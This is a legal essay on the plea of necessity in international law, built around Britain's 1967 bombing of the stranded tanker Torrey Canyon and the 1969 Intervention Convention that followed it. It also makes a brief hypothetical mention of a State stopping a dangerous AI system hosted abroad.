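# Destroying or seizing foreign property out of necessity: the Torrey Canyon, Russian Fur Seals, Estai and Caroline incidents as precedents

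## What the plea of necessity is and why these incidents are cited for it

The plea of necessity is a defence in international law. The acting State, which has broken an obligation to another State, admits what it did but claims that nothing else would have saved an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. If the plea succeeds, it precludes wrongfulness, which means that the act does not count as an international wrong even though it went against the obligation.

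The plea matters most when the State whose rights suffer (the affected State) has done nothing wrong. For example, a fire might start in a forest that spans a border, on the neighbour's side, where the neighbour's crews cannot reach it in time. The fire will spread across the border unless the threatened State's firefighters cross at once without permission. The neighbour has attacked nobody and broken no rule, and it still has the right to keep foreign officials off its soil. The International Law Commission (1980), a UN body of jurists known as the ILC, gave such a fire as an example of when necessity could excuse the crossing. The same problem arises when a foreign tanker leaks oil towards a coast, and it would arise if a foreign data centre hosted a dangerous AI system. In both cases, a State wants to destroy or stop something dangerous that belongs to somebody abroad, although the other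 State is innocent.

### The conditions of Article 25

Lawyers usually begin their analysis of the plea of necessity with Article 25 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). An earlier version appeared in 1980 as draft Article 33. The Articles are not a treaty and do not bind States by themselves. They matter so far as they restate existing law. In 1997 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, held that the conditions in this article do so, though writers have long argued over the plea.

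The ILC feared that States would abuse the plea, so it worded the article in the negative, saying that a State may not plead necessity unless it meets every condition. Its standard example of such abuse is Germany's occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, which the German Chancellor defended in the Reichstag with the words "necessity knows no law".

First, the acting State must be protecting an essential interest. The ILC declined to list such interests, because what is essential depends on the circumstances, but it did not confine them to national survival. In 1980 it mentioned economic survival, internal peace, the working of essential services and the ecology of a State's territory. Greece, for instance, argued before the ICJ's predecessor in 1938 and 1939 that it could not pay a debt to a Belgian company without endangering its public services, and Belgium's counsel accepted that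 such a reason could be valid in principle. The 1980 draft covered only the acting State's own interests, but in 2001 the ILC added those of the international community as a whole.

A grave and imminent peril must threaten that interest. When the Ottoman Empire fell behind on an indemnity to Russian claimants and blamed its finances, an arbitral tribunal found in 1912 that paying six million francs would hardly have put the Empire's existence at risk. "Imminent" ordinarily means close at hand, but in the 1997 Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case, about a joint dam project on the Danube that Hungary had abandoned, the ICJ held that a distant peril can be imminent if it is already certain and inevitable. Fear of a mere possibility is not enough. The ILC accepts, however, that experts may disagree about dangers to the environment or to large structures, and it would still allow the plea where the evidence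 reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. It did not specify how much doubt would rule out the plea.

The act must also be the only way to avert the peril. The plea fails if there was a lawful alternative, even one that costs more or is less convenient. Cooperation with other States or through an international organisation counts as an alternative. In 1931 Belgium favoured one river-transport company in the Congo during an economic slump, and Britain took up the case of a competitor, Oscar Chinn. Judge Anzilotti pointed out in his separate opinion that Belgium had chosen its measure from several possible ones, and that a government with such a choice cannot plead necessity. Under the same condition, anything beyond what is strictly needed to avert the peril is wrongful, including continuing the act after the peril has passed.

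Even if an act is the only way to protect an essential interest, necessity does not excuse it if it would seriously impair an essential interest of the affected State or of the international community. The ILC calls for a reasonable assessment of the competing interests, not just the acting State's own view of them. Firefighters who trample a strip of a neighbouring State's woodland would meet this condition, but a State that saved its capital from a flood by diverting the water onto its neighbour's capital would not.

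However great the peril, a State cannot plead necessity in two cases. The first is when the obligation excludes the plea, either expressly or by its purpose. Humanitarian rules for armed conflict are the usual example. States wrote these rules for emergencies, so an army cannot use an emergency as a reason to set them aside. The second is when the State contributed substantially to the situation. Hungary lost on this ground too, since the ICJ found that it had helped to bring about the emergency it relied on.

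Article 26 also provides that no defence in the Articles excuses the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that States cannot agree to depart from it. The ban on aggression is such a norm, so States can no longer rely on necessity to excuse invasions and annexations, as they used to. In 1980, however, the ILC left open whether the plea might still cover a brief and limited incursion to remove a danger.

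At the moment of action, only the acting State can decide whether these conditions are met, because it has no time to ask anyone else. But its decision is not final. The affected State may object that the conditions were not met, and the two States must then settle their dispute by peaceful means.

Even when the plea succeeds, Article 27 leaves open whether the State must compensate for material loss. In the 1920s Greece settled refugees from Turkey on land owned by Bulgarians who had left the country. A League of Nations commission thought it impossible to evict the refugees and proposed that Greece compensate the owners. The International Law Commission (ILC) later classed the case as one of necessity. While the ILC was drafting the 1980 text, one member said it was indispensable to indemnify the innocent State and proposed a paragraph preserving the duty to make good the damage. He spoke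 at the sitting just before the *1618th Meeting* (1980). The ILC chose to leave the question open.

### How necessity differs from the other defences

The Articles contain five other defences, and governments under pressure tend to mix them up. In its 1980 commentary, the ILC distinguished them by whether the defence depends on what the affected State did and whether the acting State had a real choice.

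| Defence | Does it depend on the affected State's conduct? | Did the acting State have a real choice? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Yes, it gave permission | Yes | Police investigate abroad at the host's invitation |
| Self-defence | Yes, it made an armed attack | Yes | A navy fires back at an attacking fleet |
| Countermeasure | Yes, it committed a prior wrong | Yes | A State suspends landing rights after the other side breaks an air treaty |
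| Force majeure | No | No | A storm drives a military aircraft over a border |
| Distress | No | Only in name | A pilot lands without permission to save the people on board |
| Necessity | No | Yes | Firefighters cross a border to stop a forest fire |

Necessity is therefore the awkward plea, because the affected State has done nothing to forfeit its rights and the acting State overrides them on purpose. In a case of distress, an official could in theory obey the rule, but he and the people in his care would almost certainly die. A government that pleads necessity has considered the obligation and decided to break it.

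Necessity is hardest to distinguish from self-defence. Both respond to a grave and imminent danger, and the two terms appear together in old diplomatic notes. They differ in the source of the danger. Self-defence requires a danger arising from the use of armed force by the State acted against, whereas necessity can be pleaded whatever the source, including a fire or a private ship.

### Why lawyers turn to incidents

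When the ILC defended the article in 2001, it relied on court cases and diplomatic episodes in which the plea had been "accepted in principle, or at least not rejected". "Not rejected" is a much weaker standard than "accepted in principle", because it would include a case in which a tribunal dismissed the plea on the facts without considering whether international law contains such a plea at all.

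Few courts had ruled on necessity at that point. There are more decisions now, and Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, speaks of "a considerable body of jurisprudence in recent years". But the rulings the ILC drew on concern matters such as unpaid debts, the Danube dam and river transport in the Congo. None decides whether a State may destroy or seize a dangerous foreign-owned object. The evidence on that question is mostly what governments have done and what they wrote to one another afterwards.

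Such evidence can count as law because much of international law is custom. Customary international law is unwritten, and it forms when States generally follow a practice in the belief that the law requires or permits it. Governments routinely send condolences after a disaster, for example, but this practice is only a courtesy because no one thinks the law requires it. An incident can supply evidence of both the practice and the belief. The bombing or seizure is practice, and the reasons the acting State gives, together with other States' replies, are evidence of what they believe the law to be.

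Lawyers may also treat a State's silence as evidence that it accepted a legal claim, if it had reason to protest and did not. They call this acquiescence. The inference is unreliable, since a government may keep quiet because the ship was worthless or because it wants good relations with the other side. And if the acting State never made a legal claim, it is hard to say what the silent States accepted.

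The way the ILC gathered its examples in 1980 also calls for some caution. It counted an episode as necessity whatever the government had called its plea at the time, including "force majeure" and "self-defence". It also chose mainly cases from fields where, in its view, nobody had really challenged the plea in principle. Both choices are defensible for a body trying to work out what a rule contains, but they make the collection weaker evidence that the rule exists, because the ILC was less likely to include episodes in which States had denied the plea outright.

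### The four incidents

Four of the incidents that lawyers cite involve the destruction or seizure of foreign property, or come close to it. In March 1967 Britain bombed the Torrey Canyon, a Liberian oil tanker that had run aground off Cornwall, to burn the oil left on board. In the Russian Fur Seals controversy, Russia acted against foreign sealing ships because it feared for the seals' survival, and in 1893 it banned sealing in an area of the high seas off its coast. In 1995 Canadian officials boarded and seized the Estai, a Spanish trawler, in a dispute over fish conservation. In December 1837 British forces entered the United States and destroyed the Caroline, an American vessel carrying men and supplies to insurgents in Canada.

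The place of the act determines which obligation the acting State breaks. On the high seas, which belong to no State, a ship is normally under the authority only of its flag State, the State in which it is registered. Article 92 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea now contains this rule, with exceptions for cases such as piracy. An official who boards a foreign trawler on the high seas, or a pilot who bombs a foreign tanker there, therefore infringes the rights of the flag State, even if the owners live elsewhere. The high seas were also larger in the nineteenth century, when most maritime States claimed a belt of three nautical miles from the shore. A coastal State may now claim twelve and control fishing out to two hundred, so the lawfulness of each act depends on the limits in force at the time.

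A State that acts on another State's territory faces a heavier obligation because it infringes that State's sovereignty. If it uses force, it must also contend with the UN Charter, which since 1945 has forbidden force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any State. Of the four cases, the wreck on the high seas is therefore the easiest to justify and the vessel moored in another State's territory the hardest, with the working ships on the high seas in between.

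The same facts matter in every incident:

- What was threatened, and how soon? The answer bears on the essential interest and the peril, and on whether there was time to try something else.
- Whose property was it? A flag State or a territorial State holds the right that the act infringes, and a private owner may have a separate claim for the loss.
- Where did it lie at the time?
- What did the acting State say in its defence? A government that invokes necessity shows what it believes the law to be. One that gives only practical reasons shows much less.
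- Who protested, and against what? In 1960 Belgium told the UN Security Council that necessity had forced it to send troops to the Congo. The debate turned on the facts, and from this the ILC inferred that nobody had denied the principle. An objection to the principle itself would have been far more damaging to the plea.
- How did it end? A court ruling is the clearest outcome and the rarest. Payment is ambiguous, since a State may owe compensation even for an act that necessity excuses.

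## Britain's bombing of the Torrey Canyon in 1967

On the morning of 18 March 1967, the oil tanker Torrey Canyon ran onto the Seven Stones reef, between Land's End and the Isles of Scilly, on its way from Kuwait to a refinery in Wales. Currents had pushed the ship off course overnight. When the captain tried to turn at the last moment, the ship did not respond, probably because he had left it on autopilot. In *Ships that Changed the Law*, the Australian judge Rares (2017) calls the grounding the world's first major oil tanker disaster.

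The ship flew the Liberian flag and had an Italian captain and crew. It belonged to the Barracuda Tanker Corporation of Bermuda, which the American company Union Oil partly owned. British Petroleum (BP) had chartered it, and the British Government owned a share of BP. The ship carried 119,328 tons of crude oil, according to *International Maritime Conventions Volume III*. The *Torrey Canyon* entry by Cedre, a French centre that studies spills, gives 121,000 metric tonnes, which is nearly the same weight.

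The reef lay outside British territorial waters, so the ship was legally on the high seas, where normally only Liberia, as the flag State, had authority over it. Over the next few weeks, British ministers often discussed the owners but hardly mentioned Liberia's rights.

### The attempt to save the ship

About 30,000 tons of oil escaped almost at once, and the Royal Navy began to spray the slick with detergent within twelve hours. The Defence Secretary, Denis Healey, told the House of Commons that oil covered more than 100 square miles of sea by Monday 20 March, and that the Government had authorised up to £500,000 for about two weeks of spraying (Hansard, 1967). Rares notes that the detergents were highly toxic and badly harmed birds and marine life. Spraying also did not deal with the oil still inside the ship.

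About 90,000 tons of oil remained aboard. The best course would have been to pump it into other tankers, but the ship's own pumps had failed, and the Navy found that no large enough tanker could safely come alongside. The oil also gave off explosive gas, so a spark from any machinery on deck could have blown the ship up. Prime Minister Harold Wilson gave these reasons in his statement of 4 April (Hansard, 1967). Home Secretary Roy Jenkins added in the debate of 10 April that pumping with other equipment would have taken weeks or even months, in calm weather (Hansard, 1967).

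The owners hired a Dutch salvage firm, which hoped to refloat the ship on the spring tides, due to peak on 27 and 28 March. The Navy's Chief Salvage Officer went aboard and supported the attempt. Representatives of the ship's owners and of the cargo's owners did not object, according to a minister's answer in Hansard. On 21 March an explosion killed the captain of the salvage team, but the others continued. John Nott, the local MP, said that fishermen who worked around the reef gave the ship no chance, and Wilson later admitted that the Government had also had doubts. On 25 March waves of oil reached the Cornish shore.

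According to ministers, gales broke the tanker in two on the evening of Sunday 26 March, though Rares dates the break to the Monday. Ministers first thought the break might help, because the bow was less firmly stuck than the stern and might now float free. By late Monday the ship was in three pieces and nobody expected to tow any of it away.

### The bombing and its results

Ministers then decided to burn the oil. Wilson called this "a great gamble", because bombs might release the oil without igniting it. Scientists had burned 1,000 gallons of Kuwaiti crude on an inland lake, but they failed to light floating oil on the open sea. A tanker fire in the Persian Gulf was also discouraging, because little more than half of the ship's oil had ignited after two months. Jenkins said explosive charges on the deck would probably have been more precise than bombs, but the weather in the days before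 Easter had made it impossible to lay them.

The attack began just before 4 p.m. on Tuesday 28 March, at low water. Naval aircraft dropped bombs to break open the tanks, and the Royal Air Force followed with aviation fuel to feed the fire. According to Rares, the aircraft fired 11 rockets and dropped 5,200 gallons of petrol, large quantities of napalm and 62,000 pounds of bombs, about a quarter of which missed. A high spring tide then put out the flames. The aircraft returned on each of the next two days to attack the tanks that still held oil.

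Accounts of what the bombing achieved differ. Jenkins told the Commons that the fire had destroyed almost all the remaining oil, and that reconnaissance aircraft had found every tank open and empty. The International Law Commission accepted that nearly all of it burned. But the oil from the empty tanks could have either burned or run into the sea. Rares writes that almost the whole cargo had already leaked out by the time the ship broke up, in which case there was little left to burn. According to the notes to the BFI's *Bombing of the Torrey Canyon*, a film of the raids, the operation "failed to ignite the oil sufficiently". Cedre lists the entire cargo as spilled. The owners' lawyers said that the bombing itself released most of the oil.

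These accounts cannot all be right, and it remains uncertain how much oil burned. On 4 April Wilson mentioned 50,000 or 60,000 tons of oil floating on the sea. If that was all that had escaped, about half the cargo was left to burn, but he gave the figure in passing, in an answer about detergent. Ministers were defending their decision and the owners' lawyers were resisting a claim for damages, so each side had a reason to prefer its own version.

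This uncertainty weakens a plea of necessity less than it may seem to, because the plea depends on the evidence reasonably available at the time. Jenkins said little oil had escaped between the break-up and the first raid, so ministers evidently believed a large amount was still on board. By Rares's figures, the oil that had already escaped went on to pollute about 120 miles of the Cornish coast and 50 miles of the Normandy coast.

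### What ministers said about the law

The Government defended the bombing as a last resort. Wilson went through the alternatives and explained why each had failed or was too dangerous. He said the disaster could have threatened beaches far beyond the West Country, where tourists spent more than £100 million a year. These points match several conditions of the plea of necessity, but he did not turn them into a legal argument. The conditions they match are an essential interest, a grave and imminent peril, and no other way to avert it. The ILC found that Britain had stressed the extreme danger and the failure of other means without offering any legal justification.

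When ministers discussed the law, they mostly said it had not mattered. In its White Paper on the disaster (Cmnd 3246), presented to Parliament on 4 April, the Government wrote that neither financial nor legal considerations had "inhibited" its action at any stage. Wilson told the Commons that the reef's position outside territorial waters had not "deterred us in any action we considered right". He also said that the Government would not have felt inhibited if it had decided that "action contrary to normal international law and practice" was required.

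That last remark is at least compatible with a plea of necessity, which also starts from an admitted breach. However, Wilson did not claim that international law excused the breach, and his statement that the law would not have stopped him is hard to read as a belief about what the law permits.

His critics in Parliament also did not suggest that the law might contain an exception for emergencies. Sir Keith Joseph, speaking for the Opposition, said that a government should respect the law but reserve the right to go outside it when the national interest justified this. David Owen, a Labour MP, was alarmed by the White Paper and said that a threat to one's own shores was no reason to flout international law. Both men treated an emergency as a possible reason to break the law.

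Joseph also suspected, with some grounds, that the boasting covered up earlier hesitation. On 20 March Healey had told the Commons that the ship was on the high seas and that Britain could not burn it without the owners' agreement. He spoke of "legal problems" as well as practical ones. The Navy minister, Maurice Foley, made a similar statement that day and, according to Joseph, again on the Friday. Joseph called the contradiction with Wilson's later account the "mystery of legality". He said that the Government had at first felt completely shackled by law and finance, which Jenkins dismissed as "rubbish".

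Other evidence also points to doubts:

- BP had advised the Government on 19 March to set fire to the ship if it could not be refloated, provided that the Government was satisfied about the legal side. Wilson said that ministers followed the advice on timing but did not concern themselves with the legal side.
- Wilson also said that the Attorney-General had been considering all the legal aspects almost from the day of the wreck. When an MP asked what thought the Government had given to the legal implications before 26 March, Wilson's written answer in Hansard (1967) merely referred him to the White Paper and the statement.
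- In the week after 26 March, a representative of the Treasury Solicitor, the Government's legal department, discussed with solicitors for the owners and insurers what Britain might have to pay for setting fire to the ship.
- The National Archives' *Working group of Officials on International Law in relation to Hazardous Cargoes* is a catalogue entry for a Cabinet Office file on such a group. The file begins on 4 April, the day of Wilson's statement.

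Later writers have repeated that people worried about the legal position. Professional Mariner's *Torrey Canyon alerted the world to the dangers that lay ahead* reports that the Navy wanted to burn the ship early on but faced questions about whether this was legal in international waters. The BFI's notes also mention fears of acting outside territorial waters. Nott told the Commons that someone in the Services had described aircraft standing by with napalm on 20 March while officials waited for the American owners. Foley called this "totally untrue".

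Ministers and officials probably had legal doubts in the first few days, but it is much less clear that these doubts delayed the bombing. The salvage experts thought they had a reasonable chance until the ship broke up, and scientists did not begin practical tests on burning the oil until the Easter weekend. These facts are enough to explain the timing.

After the bombing, Britain asked the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organisation, the UN's shipping body, to consider changes to the law. In its note, which Rares quotes, it argued that existing international law did not take adequate account of countries whose coasts a foreign shipwreck might damage. Britain might have wanted clearer rules even if it was confident that necessity covered the bombing, but in the passage Rares quotes it did not take the obvious opportunity to say that the law already allowed what it had done.

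### Why nobody protested

The ILC found that the bombing had led to no protest. As the flag State, Liberia had the best claim to protest. It did set up a Board of Investigation, but to examine the grounding rather than the bombing. Wilson was still waiting for the Board's report on 27 April, according to Hansard (1967).

France had no reason to complain, because the oil threatened its coast too. It sent a mission to Britain to learn how to deal with the oil, French servicemen helped in the Channel, and France later pursued the owners together with Britain. A United States Air Force unit helped clean Cornish beaches. Ministers did not mention any objection to the bombing from the Dutch salvors. One MP said that salvors were paid only if they saved the ship, so the firm probably had little left to protect after the ship broke up.

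Newspapers mostly criticised the Government for being too slow. *Torrey tale*, McLachlan's (1967) review of the coverage in the Spectator, described a suspicion that somebody had blundered by not finding out sooner what to do with the wreck. One newspaper had even urged the Government to destroy the ship before the salvors had finished. Lord Teynham objected in the House of Lords that this would have been illegal while there was still hope of salvage, and pointed out that British insurers carried some £4 million of the risk (Hansard). Lord Boothby told the Lords that much of the press comment had been grossly unfair, since ministers had to wait while there was hope and had to bomb once there was none (Hansard). Even the MP who said that the Government "did not show much scruple" over the bombing mainly wanted it to have removed the oil earlier (Hansard, 1967).

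The ILC qualified its finding by noting that the ship was already a wreck when Britain bombed it and that the owner seemed to have abandoned it. Both facts make the lack of protest weaker support for necessity.

The ship was a wreck, in three pieces on a reef, so bombing it did not interrupt a voyage or endanger a crew, and there was little left for anyone to defend. A government that would have protested loudly about the bombing of a working tanker might not object to the bombing of a wreck. Elystan Morgan, an MP, made the same distinction in the Commons on 10 April, saying that bombing a wreck was one thing and bombing a ship was "totally different", given international law and opinion abroad.

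Abandonment is a harder question because the word has several meanings. The crew had abandoned ship in the everyday sense, leaving in heavy seas soon after the grounding. The owners had not yet given up, and they sent men from New York to Plymouth and paid salvors to refloat the tanker. They probably regarded the ship as lost once the break-up ended that attempt, but an owner can lose hope of saving a ship without giving up its rights in what remains. The first raid came less than two days after the break-up, and ministers did not tell Parliament that the owners had renounced the wreck in that time. A minister confirmed in Hansard (1967) that Britain had made no representations to the United States Embassy asking the American Government to press the owners to do so.

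The owners' lawyers later denied that the owners had consented to the bombing. A Colonel Wooton had claimed damages for harm to plants and animals on an island that he leased. The lawyers denied liability and argued that most of the oil had escaped because the Government bombed the ship "without the consent or connivance of the owners". This was not a protest to Britain, and the lawyers had an obvious motive for blaming somebody else, but it still undermines the suggestion that the owners had quietly approved.

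Even if Barracuda had genuinely abandoned the ship or consented to the bombing, that would have settled only part of the problem, because the bombing infringed Liberia's right, which a Bermudian company could not waive. When Healey said that Britain needed agreement, he meant the owners' agreement. If Liberia consented at all, it did so by staying silent afterwards, which is weak evidence that it gave permission at the time.

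Liberia may not have cared much about the ship. Many foreign owners registered ships there for tax reasons, using Liberia's flag as a "flag of convenience". John Dunwoody, a Cornish MP, quoted a reference book that said Liberia charged modest fees and kept no control over how the ships operated. Lord Teynham defended the Liberian fleet as modern and well built, but Liberia could have had a safe fleet and still taken little interest in any one ship. A protest would also have meant defending a leaking wreck against the country whose beaches it was polluting.

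Other governments may also have stayed silent because they saw the bombing as self-defence, in the loose sense that a country may protect itself from anything that threatens it. Britain could not claim self-defence in the legal sense, because nobody had attacked it. If other governments did think this way, they accepted something close to necessity under another name. But their silence does not show whether they had any legal theory in mind.

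The simplest explanation for other governments' silence is probably shared interest. Britain and France both wanted the oil gone, other coastal States could imagine themselves in the same position, and almost nobody gained from leaving the wreck alone. The silence therefore suggests that governments found the result acceptable, but not that they thought international law permitted it. All four incidents raise the question of how far such silence can help to create a rule.

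### Would the bombing have been lawful if the owners had objected?

In 1980 the ILC argued that necessity would have made the bombing lawful even if the owners had opposed it. Whether that is right depends on when they would have objected.

If Britain had bombed the ship on 20 March, as some people wanted, and the owners had protested, a plea of necessity would very likely have failed because salvage was a lawful alternative with a reasonable chance of success. The owners' salvors were on board, the Navy's expert thought that refloating might work, and the highest tides were a week away. Nott disagreed with the experts at the time and thought that the Government should have risked a fire. He may have been right about the oil, but the salvage attempt would still have counted against the plea.

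By 28 March the case was much stronger. Refloating had failed, pumping was impracticable and oil was already on the beaches. Waiting was also dangerous. Dunwoody warned that a sunken tanker with oil in its tanks might leak for decades. The owners' only competing interest was in a broken ship, and Liberia's was its formal authority over that ship. Neither looks like an essential interest that the bombing seriously impaired. France did have an essential interest at stake, because a failed attempt to burn the oil might have sent more of it towards the French coast, but leaving the oil in the wreck also put that coast at risk.

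Critics could still have argued that Britain had contributed to the emergency. Opposition MPs complained that a Japanese tanker, the Tokyo Maru, had discharged oil off the Isles of Scilly in May 1966 and that the Government had ignored the warning. Better preparation might have given ministers more choices during the first week, but it would not have kept the Torrey Canyon off the reef. Any lack of preparation therefore does not seem like the substantial contribution that defeats a plea of necessity. The Government's share in BP does not seem like one either, because BP had chartered the ship but did not navigate it.

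The ILC's conclusion is therefore convincing for the day of the bombing. But owners have most reason to object while they still hope to save their ship, which is when the plea is weakest. The ILC was also applying the rule to events that did not occur. The flag State did not demand an explanation, so Britain never had to defend the bombing against an objection and other governments never had to take sides.

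### The claim against the owners

Britain demanded money from the owners of the ship it had bombed and did not offer to pay for the ship. The Treasury Solicitor notified the owners' lawyers of a claim on 31 March, the day after the last raid. Lawyers had already thought of a possible claim against the Government. Cline (1967), in *Canyon law*, a column in the Spectator, thought that an Englishman would have a good claim to compensation if the Government destroyed his property, unless a statute or a legal principle authorised it. He was less sure about a foreigner who had hired out his ship to an English company.

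Britain took months to find a court in which to sue. Wilson boasted on 4 April that "we have slapped in our writ right away", but the Attorney-General, Sir Elwyn Jones, soon had to concede in Parliament that officials were still deciding where to sue, with Britain, the United States, Bermuda and Liberia under consideration. The Torrey Canyon had sunk, and its owners, Barracuda, were in Bermuda, outside the direct reach of the English courts. Britain issued a writ in London on 4 May that named two of Barracuda's other tankers, and by late June it had also begun an action in Bermuda, as Jones reported in Hansard (1967).

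On 15 July, one of those tankers, the Lake Palourde, entered Singapore harbour to collect wire rope. A British Government lawyer and a court bailiff boarded it within minutes and fixed an arrest warrant to the mast. The owners' insurer had to provide a £3 million bond before the ship could leave. French lawyers chased it in a launch as it left but had to give up at the three-mile limit, and France arrested it only a year later, in Rotterdam. Meanwhile, Barracuda and Union Oil asked a New York court to limit their liability to 50 dollars, according to Hansard (1967).

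The claim itself was also difficult because English law generally required proof of negligence. In an earlier case, the master of a tanker stranded near Southport had discharged 400 tons of oil to save his ship and crew. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the town could not succeed in trespass or nuisance without showing negligence, because the danger to the crew had made the discharge necessary. Here, necessity in domestic law protected the polluter. The captain's mistakes made negligence easier to prove against the Torrey Canyon, but Rares notes that the owners could have limited their liability under English law to about £1.75 million.

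On 11 November 1969 Jones announced a settlement, recorded in Hansard (1969). The owners and charterers would pay £3 million, which Britain and France would share equally. The two governments had put their losses at about £6 million. The owners continued to deny liability but offered up to £25,000 for private claimants. Jones defended the compromise by pointing to years of expensive litigation abroad and to "complex and unique points of law".

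The settlement prevented a trial that might have produced a ruling on the bombing. If the owners had repeated the argument from Colonel Wooton's case, a judge would have had to consider how much of the damage Britain itself had caused, and perhaps whether it had been entitled to bomb the ship. The settlement also provides little evidence on whether a State must compensate the owner of property that it destroys out of necessity, since the owners were paying for the oil damage and the governments were not paying for the ship. When Jones spoke, a diplomatic conference was already meeting in Brussels to draft a treaty on what coastal States may do about such wrecks.

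## The treaty right to destroy a foreign ship that threatens a coast

The Brussels conference adopted its treaty, usually called the Intervention Convention, on 29 November 1969. It allows a coastal State to act against a foreign ship on the high seas without the flag State's permission if an accident threatens its coast with serious oil pollution. The State may take such measures "as may be necessary", so it may destroy the ship if milder measures would not work, although the treaty does not mention bombing or sinking.

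A State that uses this right does not need to plead necessity. It has not broken an obligation to the flag State, because both States agreed in advance that such measures are lawful.

### From the British request to the Brussels conference

The Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organisation (IMCO) took up the British request at a special meeting of its Council on 4 and 5 May 1967, about five weeks after the bombing. A right to destroy wrecks was only a small part of what Britain wanted to discuss. Britain's other suggestions included traffic lanes in crowded waters, speed limits, new rules for tanker design and compulsory insurance for shipowners, according to Reuters.

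The Council set up a legal committee, and Britain sent it a list of 18 points. When the Foreign Office minister Fred Mulley reported this to the Commons in June, MPs asked him about compensation, sea lanes and a guarantee fund, but not about the right to act against a ship (Hansard). Britain then sent what another minister called a strong delegation to the committee's first meeting and promised to write working papers for it (Hansard, 1967).

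The committee had a text by December 1968. IMCO circulated its *Draft Convention On Rights Of Coastal States To Intervene In Casualties* (1969) to governments for comment and made it a basic working document for the Brussels conference. The final treaty stayed very close to the committee's draft, so governments had probably agreed on most of its terms before the conference opened. An IMCO Assembly resolution, published by IMO (IMCO's present name), provided for a single conference on both public and private law. Delegates therefore dealt with both what States may do to foreign ships and what shipowners must pay for oil damage. This may have made compromise easier, because a government that disliked one text could hope to gain from the other.

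Coastal States presumably wanted to act before oil reached their beaches, without first having to find a ship's owner in Bermuda or New York. Flag States had reason to fear that a coastal State would use any engine failure as an excuse to give orders to foreign ships. Shipowners and their insurers could lose a ship that salvors might have saved. Many governments had interests on both sides. Britain's beaches had been polluted, but British insurers had also carried part of the risk on the Torrey Canyon.

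Under the treaty, coastal States can act without anybody's consent and make the first judgement of the danger themselves. Flag States obtained a high threshold of harm for intervention, a duty to consult them and access to arbitration. They also kept warships and other government ships on non-commercial service out of the treaty. The preamble states that the measures "do not affect the principle of freedom of the high seas", which reassured shipping countries that the treaty made an exception and did not extend coastal waters.

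Major shipping countries accepted this bargain. The treaty needed fifteen States to join before it could take effect, and it came into force on 6 May 1975. The United Nations' *International Convention relating to intervention on the high seas* (1975) lists Britain as joining in January 1971, France in May 1972 and Liberia in September 1972. Japan and Norway were also among the first fifteen. Liberia had said nothing about the bombing of its ship, but by joining the treaty it expressly agreed that other parties could take such measures against Liberian ships in future.

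### How a coastal State may use the right

The right arises when there is a "maritime casualty". The *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas*, as reproduced by Université Laval, defines this as a collision, stranding or other incident of navigation, or any other occurrence that causes material damage to a ship or cargo or an imminent threat of such damage. A tanker drifting towards rocks with failed steering could therefore qualify before it hits them, but a sound tanker would not qualify merely because it looks old and badly run.

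The casualty must also create a "grave and imminent danger" of oil pollution to the coastline or related interests, and must reasonably be expected to have "major harmful consequences". The treaty does not define "grave" or "imminent", or set a minimum quantity of oil. It does specify the related interests, which include wildlife, tourist attractions, fisheries that provide an essential livelihood, and the health of the coastal population.

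Before acting, the coastal State must consult the other affected States, particularly the flag State. It must also notify any person or company whose interests it knows the measures are likely to affect, and take their views into account. If any of them object, the coastal State may still go ahead, provided it meets the other conditions.

The coastal State may also consult independent experts from a list that IMCO maintains. Doing so would be useful later if the flag State claimed that there had been no real danger.

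In "cases of extreme urgency" the coastal State may skip these steps or break off consultations. The exception is necessary because a ship can break up within hours, but it is open to abuse because the coastal State decides at the time whether the case is urgent enough. Even then, the State must do its best to avoid risk to human life and to help people in distress, and it must promptly report what it has done to the States and owners concerned and to IMCO.

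The measures must be proportionate to the actual or threatened damage. Proportionality depends on how large and how probable the damage would be without the measures, how likely the measures are to work, and how much damage they might do themselves. They must not go beyond what is reasonably necessary and must stop once they have achieved their purpose. The Institute of International Law (1969), an association of international lawyers, adopted almost the same rules in a resolution, but added that measures must stop once they obviously cannot succeed. The treaty lacks these words, but a State that kept bombing a wreck without any prospect of success would have trouble showing that the later raids were reasonably necessary.

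A State that breaches the treaty and causes damage must pay compensation, but only for damage from measures that exceeded what was reasonably necessary. If a State burns a wreck without consulting the flag State, although it had plenty of time to do so, it has breached the treaty. But if the burning itself was reasonable, the State does not seem to owe anything under this provision, which weakens the duty to consult.

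If negotiations fail, any of the States concerned may take a dispute over the measures or the compensation to conciliation and then to arbitration. The intervening State cannot refuse the request just because the claimant has not exhausted the remedies available in that State's courts. Private owners may negotiate for themselves, but only a State that is party to the treaty can demand conciliation or arbitration.

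### The Torrey Canyon under the 1969 rules

Britain would have met the treaty's conditions for acting quite easily. The ship had stranded, oil was already on the Cornish beaches, and far more was believed to be in the tanks. The tourist trade that Wilson described to the Commons is one of the interests the treaty protects. *International Maritime Conventions Volume III* reports that the Liberian Board of Investigation later blamed the stranding solely on the captain's negligence, but this would not have mattered, because the right to intervene does not depend on fault.

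The treaty would also have removed the need for the owners' agreement, which had worried Healey. Britain would only have had to tell the owners what it planned and consider their reply. Britain came close to doing so when a government lawyer discussed payment for a fire with the owners' solicitors. If that conversation took place before the first raid, it gave the owners a rough form of notice.

Consultation with Liberia is the clearest gap. Ministers gave Parliament no account of asking Liberia about the bombing. Britain had time to warn Liberia that it might burn the wreck if the salvage failed, because the tanker was on the reef for more than a week before it broke up and Britain had been considering fire from the beginning. This weakens any argument that the case became extremely urgent only when the ship broke up, less than two days before the first raid. France also had a right to consultation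 as an affected State. French officials came to Britain to learn how to treat the oil, but that was not consultation about the bombing.

Britain took plenty of expert advice from the Navy, BP and scientists. These were not the independent experts the treaty refers to, since the Navy answered to the Government and BP had chartered the ship. But this would not have broken the treaty, because consulting independent experts is optional.

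Whether the bombing was proportionate is a closer question. The threatened damage was large and very likely, but the bombing was a gamble by Wilson's own account. Still, a failed attempt would have released oil that was likely to escape anyway, from a ship that nobody could refloat, so even a modest chance of success was probably enough to make the bombing proportionate. The return raids are also defensible, because ministers believed that some tanks still held oil.

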